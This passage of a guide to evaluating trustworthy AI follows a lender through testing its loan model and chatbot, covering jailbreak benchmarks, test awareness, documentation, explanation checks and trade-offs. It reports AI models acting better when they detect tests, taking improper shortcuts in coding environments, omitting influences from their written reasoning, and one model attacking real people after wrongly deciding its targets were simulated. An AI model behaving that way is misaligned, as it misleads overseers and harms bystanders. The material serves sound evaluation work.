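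MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 39 text models scored an average of 19.81 points lower under attack than in normal use. All of them did worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade. The results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, rates three systems Very Good and none Excellent, but it doesn't name the systems. Buyers can therefore learn that a good safety grade usually overstates resistance to attack, but not which product to choose. The attacks were already public, so a determined expert would probably do more damage.

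Newer results suggest that models now differ widely in how well their safeguards resist attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. The estimates run from $58 to more than $14,000. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, but they tried only certain attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort.

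The lender can use such results to shorten its list of suppliers, but few customers will ask a loan chatbot about violent crime. It should worry more that someone will persuade the chatbot to reveal another person's balance or promise to cancel a debt. Its outside tester should attempt both in a fixed amount of time, using the finished chatbot with all its filters, because an attacker would face the same system.

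### How tests mislead

Test data can differ from real use without anyone noticing. Stanford HAI reports that on a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. A bank in Ljubljana that tested its chatbot only in standard Slovenian would badly overestimate how well it served customers who use dialect. One protection is to run a new system on live applications for a month alongside the existing process, comparing its decisions with the existing ones but not acting on them.

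The answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used airline tasks from a public set of 50, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50, such as incorrect answers or ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose considerably when the team dropped those tasks. Models also appeared better at judging their own confidence, because they no longer lost marks for confidently giving a right answer that the key listed as wrong. Testers should check the task for errors before attributing a failure to the system.

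Even careful developers can build benchmarks with faults. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of a list of faults that the developers of an early version of AILuminate found in their own test. These faults could have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the next version, and more faults were found in the following months.

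A benchmark is much less useful for comparing systems when they all do well on it. HELM Safety combines five sets of safety questions, and most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 on it. If two suppliers offer the lender chatbots that pass 97% and 98% of 500 questions, the chatbots fail 15 and 10 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lender should treat the two as equal on this test and choose between them with harder questions from its own business.

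A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing antisemitic messages and praising Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its filters. Any safety test from the week before would have covered a different version. The lender should record the exact version it tested and have a contract that requires its supplier to give notice of changes, so the lender can repeat the tests.

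### Models that recognise tests

Large language models can often distinguish a test from real use, unlike a loan model that adds up points. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months. Based on its tests of models before release, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

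A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this effect in its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites these figures and complains, fairly, that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the behaviour changed or whether it improved.

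*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to take improper shortcuts. The model took one in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the result is what one would expect from a model that behaves better when it believes it is being watched.

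OpenAI found the opposite in its own models. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. Models may therefore fail some tests because they have guessed the wrong purpose. This is stronger evidence than a result from one tempting environment, but it depends on how closely the real situations matched the tests.

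A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

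The lender can't find out how its chatbot interprets a test conversation, but it can make the tests hard to distinguish from real conversations. Test customers should have ordinary names and untidy account histories, and their messages should arrive through the same channel as real customers' messages. The lender can then compare the test results with real chats from a short trial. Suppose the chatbot fails 8 of 200 test conversations (4%), and staff who read 300 real chats find 27 failures (9%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100. The chatbot may perform better when it detects a test, or the test conversations may be too easy. In either case, the lender should use the 9% figure when it decides whether to release the chatbot.

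## Documenting and explaining a system

The lender now has a thick file of test results, but its complaints team still has nothing to tell a refused applicant.

Transparency involves four tasks, each with a different audience:

| Task | Main audience | Usual instrument | A check on its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that AI is in use | Customers and applicants | A notice | Ask customers afterwards whether they knew |
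| Document how the makers built and tested the system | Buyers, regulators, researchers | A model card or system card | Give a newcomer the card and a list of questions |
| Explain one result | The person affected, and staff who handle complaints | A letter giving reasons | Change the stated reasons and see whether the result changes |
| Keep records of decisions | Investigators, auditors, courts | Logs | Reconstruct old decisions from the records alone |

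The last column matters because it is easy to have all four instruments and still leave everyone in the dark.

### Telling people that AI is in use

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, left most of it alone. The law firm guide Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* treats the article as four separate obligations, and one system can trigger several of them:

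- Providers of systems that interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add machine-readable marks to the output.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

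Providers whose generators were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The European Commission approved the text of its guidelines less than two weeks before the duties began. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, so companies had to start complying without them.

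Under the guidelines, having a procedure is not enough. A publisher can leave AI-generated text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that this review must be substantive, and that any material change by an AI after sign-off cancels the exception.

The lender's chatbot opens with "You are chatting with an AI assistant". To find out whether this notice works, the lender asks 100 customers after their chats whether they were talking to a person or to software. If 12 of them say a person, then probably between 6% and 20% of all customers mistake the chatbot for a person despite the notice. Some will have scrolled past it. Others may not have noticed when the chatbot transferred them to a member of staff, or back again, so the lender should repeat the notice at those points.

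The loan model doesn't interact directly with people, so the duty on interactive systems doesn't cover it. Article 26 of the Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but this duty won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The lender could tell applicants now by adding a sentence to its application form.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

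Current documentation practice grew out of two proposals by AI researchers. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended use. A dataset's makers would answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a short document for each trained model, listing the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people.

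A system card describes the product built around a model, including its filters and rules of use. Developers of large language models now usually publish one with each major release. Some cards are well over a hundred pages long and are mostly about safety tests.

The length of a card is a poor guide to what it contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares two cards from OpenAI. The GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated classifiers find people who break the usage rules, and what happens to those people. The later card for the o3 model had much less on this subject. Six of the 13 companies in the index scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

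Cards for smaller models have a similar weakness. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers completed the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although buyers most need the last two. Deng and colleagues also found, in the industry studies they reviewed, that companies increasingly use documentation but that it is often poorly adapted to particular applications.

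The lender can check its own card in an afternoon by giving it to a loan officer who has never seen it, along with ten practical questions. These might include whether the officer may use the system for business loans, whose customers were used to measure the repayment rate, and whom to call if something looks wrong. Any question the officer can't answer points to a gap in the card. Someone else then picks 20 factual claims from the card at random and traces each to a dated test result. Even if all 20 are correct, as many as 14% of the claims in a long card could still be wrong, so the lender should check every claim that affects a decision.

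### NIST's draft templates

NIST published draft templates for public documentation in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) recommends that documents be correct, comprehensible, informative, judicious, up to date, consistent with other documentation, easy to find and easy to maintain. "Judicious" means leaving out private or proprietary information and anything the reader doesn't need. These qualities conflict, since a more informative document is harder to read and goes out of date sooner.

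The model template has eight main fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is mandatory. Governance is recommended and the other six, including evaluation, are optional, so a document that only identifies the model would conform. A more detailed default version recommends evaluation but doesn't require it. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which fields it has filled in.

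The templates are this loose because they are meant for any organisation and any kind of model, and anyone can write a stricter "profile" for a particular sector. For example, an association of lenders could make evaluation mandatory and add a field for repayment rates by type of borrower.

The more serious gap is that the templates cover datasets and models but not whole systems. The lender's loan system consists of a scoring model, a language model that reads the free text, a cut-off, and a rule that sends borderline cases to a loan officer. Two completed NIST templates could describe both models fully and still omit the cut-off, which decides who gets a loan. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level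 guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems to future work because the practice of documenting them is less mature.

Comments on the draft closed on 16 September. NIST plans to revise it, possibly for the last time, and will then submit it to international standards bodies. Those bodies may change it further, and any resulting standard would be voluntary.

### What a supplier must tell the lender

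From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require the supplier of the loan model to provide instructions for use. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, these must give the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the supplier measured it, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks, arrangements for human oversight, and maintenance needs.

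Some of the most useful items are qualified. The supplier has to report performance for particular groups of people, and describe its training data, only "when appropriate". It has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A supplier could read these phrases narrowly, so the contract should list the items the lender wants.

Article 13 is also meant to inform deployers rather than the public. Article 11 requires separate technical documentation, which regulators use to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may provide this documentation in a simplified form. Neither article requires anyone to give the information to applicants.

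### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to measure developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind the lender's chatbot.) The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and then settled their differences. Each company could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

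The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The two editions are hard to compare, so they don't establish that the industry became much more secretive in a year. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and altered the other 36, often to make them stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. The team also changed how it gathered information. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all 14 developers submitted their own reports, which often contained information they had never published. Only seven did so in 2025. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources, and these scored about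 half as much on average as the submitted ones.

The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, average only about 22 points. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of the nine companies that appear in both editions, and the average for those eight fell from about 53 to 47. The ninth, AI21 Labs, also dropped slightly. This six-point fall is much smaller than the overall fall of 17, but some individual scores moved much further in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29.

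Some of the decline is certainly real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much text it had trained its model on, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. The researchers expect EU rules on summarising training data to raise scores in 2026. There is no sign yet of a 2026 edition, and the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 results as the latest.

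The Index measures whether a company discloses something, so a high score doesn't show that its model works. For a buyer, the individual indicators are more useful than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from training on those questions. Only four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models.

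The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need this information because they take on some of the model's risks. If that is right, a lender that asks its supplier for documents has a fair chance of getting them.

### Testing the explanation for one refused loan

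US credit rules entitle a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the decision, and EU law gives people rights to an explanation of some automated decisions. Suppose a lender's letter tells an applicant that they were refused because they had too much debt relative to income and too little time in their current job. The explanation is faithful only if these are the factors that actually produced the refusal, however sensible they sound.

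The lender's system adds up points and approves anyone with 60 or more:

| Factor | This applicant | Typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 8 | 18 |
| Time in current job | 6 | 9 |
| Stated purpose of the loan | 3 | 12 |
| Payment history | 25 | 25 |
| Savings | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 52 | 74 |

The lender tests the letter by replacing one factor at a time with its typical value and rerunning the application. With typical debt, the applicant scores 62 and gets the loan. With typical time in the job, the applicant scores 55 and is still refused. With a typical loan purpose, which the letter doesn't mention, the applicant scores 61 and gets the loan.

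Replacing both stated reasons, debt and job, gives 65, an approval, so a tester who tried only that would have passed the letter. The mistake shows up in the reverse test, where the lender starts with the typical approved applicant and puts in this applicant's debt and job. The total is 61, still an approval, so those two reasons could not have caused the refusal by themselves. Putting in this applicant's debt and loan purpose instead gives 55, a refusal, so the letter should have named those two.

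The corrected letter is awkward for the lender because the points for loan purpose depend on the applicant's own description, and the system failed its test on rewording. This applicant may have lost the loan because of how they described a new boiler. Testing explanations can reveal this sort of fault, which is one of the best reasons to do it.

The result also depends on what the lender substitutes. If it used the average debt for all applicants, and that earned 14 points, the applicant would reach only 58 and debt would no longer look decisive. Leaving a field blank can be worse if the software treats the blank as zero. The lender should therefore choose its substitute values in advance and record them with the results.

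With a points system, staff could read the reasons from the table. More complex models need software such as SHAP or LIME, which estimates how much each factor contributed to a result. Those estimates can be wrong too, and the lender can test them in the same way across many letters. Suppose it replaces the factors named in 200 refusal letters, and 150 of the refusals become approvals. Replacing the same number of unnamed factors, chosen at random, produces 40 approvals. The letters are clearly informative, but 50 refusals remain unexplained. Some of these letters will have named the wrong factors, while other applicants will have been too far below the cut-off for any two changes to get them approved. Comparing how far the scores moved would help separate the two groups.

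### How people misread explanations

A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two common tools for explaining models and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These were professionals, so a loan officer or an applicant would probably do no better with the same charts. The tools have improved since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at interpreting them.

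*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. About 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but they followed them about as much as everyone else did. They were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

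The lender should check how its explanations affect the people who read them. It can show 20 loan officers a mixture of sound and faulty refusals, give explanations to half of the officers, and count how many faults each group catches. For applicants, a simpler test is to ask what they would change before applying again. If the refusal letter gives debt as the reason but most applicants say they would look for a new job, the letter needs rewriting.

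### When a model explains itself

A language model will explain its answer if asked, and many models write out their reasoning before they reply, but this text can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

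Those models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without written working. Later in 2025, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that on tasks too hard to complete without written reasoning, models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing unless they had considerable help. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a passing influence. Unfortunately, a loan applicant is more likely to worry about passing influences, such as a surname or an address.

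The Transparency Index awards a point for showing users the text that a model generates on the way to its answer. Showing this text is useful, but the lender shouldn't copy it into a refusal letter. When a customer asks why the lender refused a loan, its chatbot should retrieve reasons on file that somebody has tested instead of generating new ones.

### Keeping records that can reproduce a decision

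Suppose an applicant complains eight months after being refused a loan. To investigate, the complaints team needs the application as it arrived, the versions of the scoring model and the language model, the score, the cut-off in force on the day of the decision, any change by a loan officer and the refusal letter. It also needs the category that the language model assigned to the free text, because running the model again on the same text may give a different answer.

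Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so the supplier of a loan system has to work out which events are relevant. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, although other laws may require longer. A lender that deleted everything after six months would have nothing to show an applicant who complained later, so it should keep the records at least until the deadline for complaints and lawsuits has passed.

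To check its records, the lender can choose 30 old decisions at random and ask someone outside the team to reproduce each score using only the files, which an outside auditor will also want. If that person reproduces 27, the true share of reproducible decisions is probably between 73% and 98%. The three failures will usually be more informative than the percentage. They might all come from the week of a software update, when nobody recorded the new version number.

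### Whether disclosure changes decisions

Telling people that they are dealing with AI can greatly change what they do. In a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, about 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it identified itself at the start of the call. People are now far more used to chatbots, so the effect may be smaller. But the experiment shows why a company might prefer not to disclose that it uses a chatbot, and why the law needs to require disclosure.

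There is less evidence on documentation. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had poor ones or none, and downloads then rose moderately. This suggests that documentation attracts users, but it doesn't show that they chose a more suitable model or that anyone decided against a model after reading its limitations.

Documentation may have more effect on the people who write it than on its readers. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, and that compiling a document brings together facts scattered across teams. This effect is plausible and fits the lender's experience with the refusal letter, but it is hard to prove, because a company that documents its work carefully probably does other things carefully too. The lender can at least list every change it makes because of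 something it found while writing a card or testing an explanation. If the list is still empty after a year, the documents are probably not influencing anyone inside the company.

### What to withhold

Some details should stay private. Training records may reveal personal information, and a full account of how a fraud-detection system works would help fraudsters. Google gave the Index researchers specific reasons for withholding some information, including the risk that someone could tamper with its training data or that competitors could work out its methods from figures on computing power. Anthropic's entries for 27 of the 100 indicators used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property.

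A specific reason for withholding information is better because outsiders can argue with it. For example, 8 of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues believe companies could disclose this much with little or no loss of security, even though security can sound like a reason to refuse almost any disclosure.

For each factor in the loan system, the lender can ask what applicants would do if they knew about it. If they learn that lower debt earns more points, some will pay off debt, which makes them safer borrowers, so the lender should publish that rule. If they learn that "home improvement" earns more points than "paying bills", applicants will soon give home improvement as the purpose even when it isn't true. The lender could keep that rule secret, but it would still have to tell a refused applicant if the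 loan's purpose was one of the main reasons, and other applicants would find out, so a factor that stops working once people know about it is probably not worth keeping.

The lender can withhold a detail from the public but still share it with others. It might publish a two-page summary, give the regulator the full points table, and let an outside tester see the fraud rules under a confidentiality agreement. For each omission, it should record the reason, who approved it and when someone will review it, because a trade secret from 2026 may be common knowledge by 2028.

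## Deciding when two properties conflict

Publishing the rules of a loan system makes it more transparent but also easier to cheat, and many other pairs of properties conflict too. The lender has so far tested each property separately. It also needs to know how improving one affects the others, and how much of one it would give up for another.

### Improving one property at a time

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, trained models to classify photographs of faces by gender. On four datasets, they tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness in turn, and measured what happened to the rest:

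| Training method | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
| Fairness methods | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Explainability and robustness, and fairness itself in the other models |
| Local gradient alignment | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
| Data augmentation | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

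Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model and adds random noise, so that outsiders can't easily tell whose data the developers used. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. None of the methods improved all four properties. Differential privacy did the most damage, and Stanford HAI reports that accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points. A lender shouldn't expect the same numbers from a loan model, but it should check for side effects.

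Noise usually hurts small groups most. Suppose the lender publishes the number of customers in default at each branch, after adding noise that typically shifts the number by 5. That shift changes the default rate by 0.05 percentage points at a branch with 10,000 customers, but by 5 points at a branch with 100. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, explains that during training a model learns most from the cases it gets wrong, which often come from under-represented groups, and that differential privacy caps the influence of those cases.

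*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied institutions that train a shared model without exchanging their data. Fairness here means the model works equally well for every institution. In a test on Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data.

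The team divided 4,320 public brain scans among simulated institutions, 50 by default, which would give each about 86 scans. Hospitals with thousands of scans would probably lose less. Two methods that use encryption instead of noise kept fairness steadier, but needed two to three times as much computing power. They also can't fully replace noise, because encrypting what the institutions send each other doesn't stop someone from probing the finished model for training data.

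Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found a similar result for language models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, they trained four small models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, a standard way to make chatbots more helpful. On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral acts, but their truthfulness fell by 25%, they leaked 12% more private information, and their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%. The researchers suspect that the training taught the models to agree with users. The largest model had only seven billion parameters and all four are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products.

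### Conflicts in newer language models

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models. The clearest conflict was that models better at resisting jailbreaks tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with a correlation of -0.39.

A correlation of that size accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models, so a model can do well or badly at both. GPT-5 scored 90.2 for resisting jailbreaks and 87.9 for answering harmless questions, while the older Claude 3.5 scored 70.5 and 67.2. A developer in Claude 3.5's position could improve both, and would have to choose between them only when it had run out of ways to do that.

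Privacy scores were only weakly related to scores for most of the other properties, so a buyer can't infer good privacy from a good safety score. GPT-5's overall score was 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. Privacy fell by more than two points in five of the seven model families compared across versions. It rose slightly from Grok 3 to Grok 4, so a more capable model isn't necessarily worse at privacy. Developers change many things between versions, so these comparisons can't show which change lowered the privacy scores. The study's leading commercial models date from 2025.

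### Which conflicts are unavoidable

A few conflicts are mathematical, such as the one between calibration and equal error rates, and better software won't remove them. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond incompatibility*, describe several notions of fairness as mutually incompatible under realistic assumptions. According to Cresswell, fairness and privacy also seem intrinsically opposed, since bias tests usually need sensitive data. The lender can reduce the loss of privacy by having an outside organisation hold the data, but can't eliminate it.

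Most other conflicts seem to depend on the method or the data. Cresswell found harmful interactions between every pair of five properties, but deliberately looked for harm. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions, some of them beneficial. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) summarises that catalogue and lists robustness and privacy as helping each other. But Cresswell cites a study in which all six defences against manipulated inputs made it easier to discover whose records were in the training data. Both can be right, since there are many ways to make a model robust. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that fairness and robustness have also risen together in some studies.

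Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Deniz and colleagues found that one form of distillation cut a model's score for resisting manipulated inputs from 56.9 to 2.6, while another did much less damage and improved the score on one model. The lender should therefore ask whether a different method or more data would avoid a conflict before giving anything up.

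### Choosing between three loan models

Suppose the lender wants to replace its loan model and tests three candidates on past applications:

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Impact ratio | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 8% | 0.95 | 0.923 |
| B | 0.87 | 2% | 0.84 | 0.897 |
| C | 0.89 | 3% | 0.76 | 0.873 |

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when the lender rewords an application and adds typing errors.

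One way to choose is to compute a **weighted score**. The last column averages accuracy, one minus the flip rate, and the impact ratio with equal weights. A has the highest score, (0.90 + 0.92 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.923.

Even equal weights imply trade-offs that nobody at the lender has chosen. In this average, one extra changed decision per 100 cancels out one extra correct decision per 100, or a rise of 0.01 in the impact ratio. Model A changes its decisions four times as often as B, but this lowers its average by only 0.02. If accuracy and the impact ratio share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A only when the flip rate gets more than about 54% of the weight.

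The lender could instead set **minimum thresholds** and choose among the models that pass. Suppose it requires a flip rate of at most 4% and an impact ratio of at least 0.80. The flip-rate limit is higher than the earlier 2% because this test is harsher than rewording alone. Model A fails on the flip rate and C fails on the ratio. Only B passes, although it is the least accurate of the three.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends thresholds for software that reads documents such as bank statements. A program can read nearly every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, and a good average would hide the error. Lonkar would set the thresholds before anyone sees the results, and use a weighted score only to rank systems that meet the thresholds.

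Lonkar also requires the limits to allow for statistical uncertainty, which matters for B. If B approved 50% of 600 men and 42% of 400 women, the 95% interval for its ratio of 0.84 would run from about 0.73 to 0.97. To get the whole interval above 0.80, the lender would need about 8,300 applicants in the same proportions. It could get that many by running the model on several years of old applications.

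Thresholds are no help if every model fails, and they can rule out a good model over a small miss. The alternative is **case-by-case judgement with written reasons**. Sanderson and colleagues describe a version from medical ethics, which allows people to override one property for another only under six conditions:

- They have a stronger justification for the property they favour.
- They have a realistic chance of achieving what they want.
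- No morally better alternative exists.
- They infringe the other property as little as possible.
- They keep the harmful effects to a minimum.
- They treat the people affected impartially.

Suppose a manager argues for C because 0.76 is close to 0.80 and C is more accurate than B. Per 1,000 applicants, C would make about 20 more correct decisions than B, but if both models approve half of the men, C would also approve 16 fewer women. The lender would want to know how many of those women would have repaid. Even without that figure, the argument looks weak under the third condition, because B has similar accuracy and meets the threshold.

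The argument for A is better because it is the most accurate model and has the best impact ratio. If most of its changed decisions involve applicants near the cut-off, as they did with the current system, the lender could send those applicants to loan officers. It could then use A if fewer than 4% of the automatic decisions changed in a new test. The lender would not have found this solution from the average or the thresholds.

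One weakness of judgement is that a manager who wants a particular model can usually think of a reason for it. Sanderson and colleagues also point out that two teams could apply the same six conditions and reach different decisions. The lender should probably set thresholds for any property it is unwilling to trade off, use a score or its judgement for the rest, and require written reasons for any exception.

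### What a single trust score hides

A composite trust score is a weighted score that covers more properties, and it can hide large changes in them. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports scores for a small model, Gemma 1.1 7B, before and after compression, which removes part of a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. With one compression method, the overall score fell only from 64.0 to 61.4, but fairness rose by almost 10 points, while ethics and privacy each fell by more than 7 and robustness fell by 5.

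Some designers try to prevent this with a cap. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores for an AI agent into a total out of 100, but limits the total to 30 if security or either of two other components scores 29.9 or below. This is better than a plain average, though the cut-off is abrupt. If all ten scores had equal weight, an agent with nine scores of 90 and a security score of 31 would get 84.1, but with a security score of 29 it would get 30. AgentAudit's weights are unequal, and the lowest goes to execution integrity, which measures whether an agent follows the expected steps. Yet a very low score for execution integrity also triggers the cap. That may be reasonable, but a buyer who sees only the total can't judge whether it is.

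Changing the weights can also change which model ranks first. Deniz and colleagues ranked their top 15 models for six kinds of user, such as a hospital and a programming team. Switching from one kind of user to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs, and GPT-4o's best and worst positions were 13 places apart.

Still, there is a good case for composite scores. Deniz and colleagues give nine scores to each of 121 models, and a buyer needs some way to turn those 1,089 numbers into a shortlist. When the researchers tried 10,000 random sets of weights, the broad tiers of better and worse models stayed fairly stable, although the order within them changed. A formula also applies the same criteria to every supplier, which a committee may not. Schreiner and Kemmerzell, in *Towards a Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy AI*, support combined scores as a practical tool, even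 though their experiments on faces found so many conflicts. Papademas and colleagues propose calculating trustworthiness with algorithms designed to rank web pages, so that assessments depend less on an organisation's opinion of itself.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) criticises plain averages for ignoring what users care about and builds a trustworthiness score from users' preferences. This helps if those preferences are the right ones to follow, but a loan model also affects applicants, who don't choose it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that providers should declare and justify the weight they give each property in a standard format, so that regulators can compare them. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends publishing a breakdown with any composite score.

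With those safeguards, the lender can use a trust score to shortlist suppliers, but it shouldn't approve a system or an update on the total alone. A rule that accepted any update with a higher total would have allowed the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, despite the large drop in privacy. The lender could block any update that lowers a single property by more than 5 points until someone has investigated the drop.

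### Who decides and what to record

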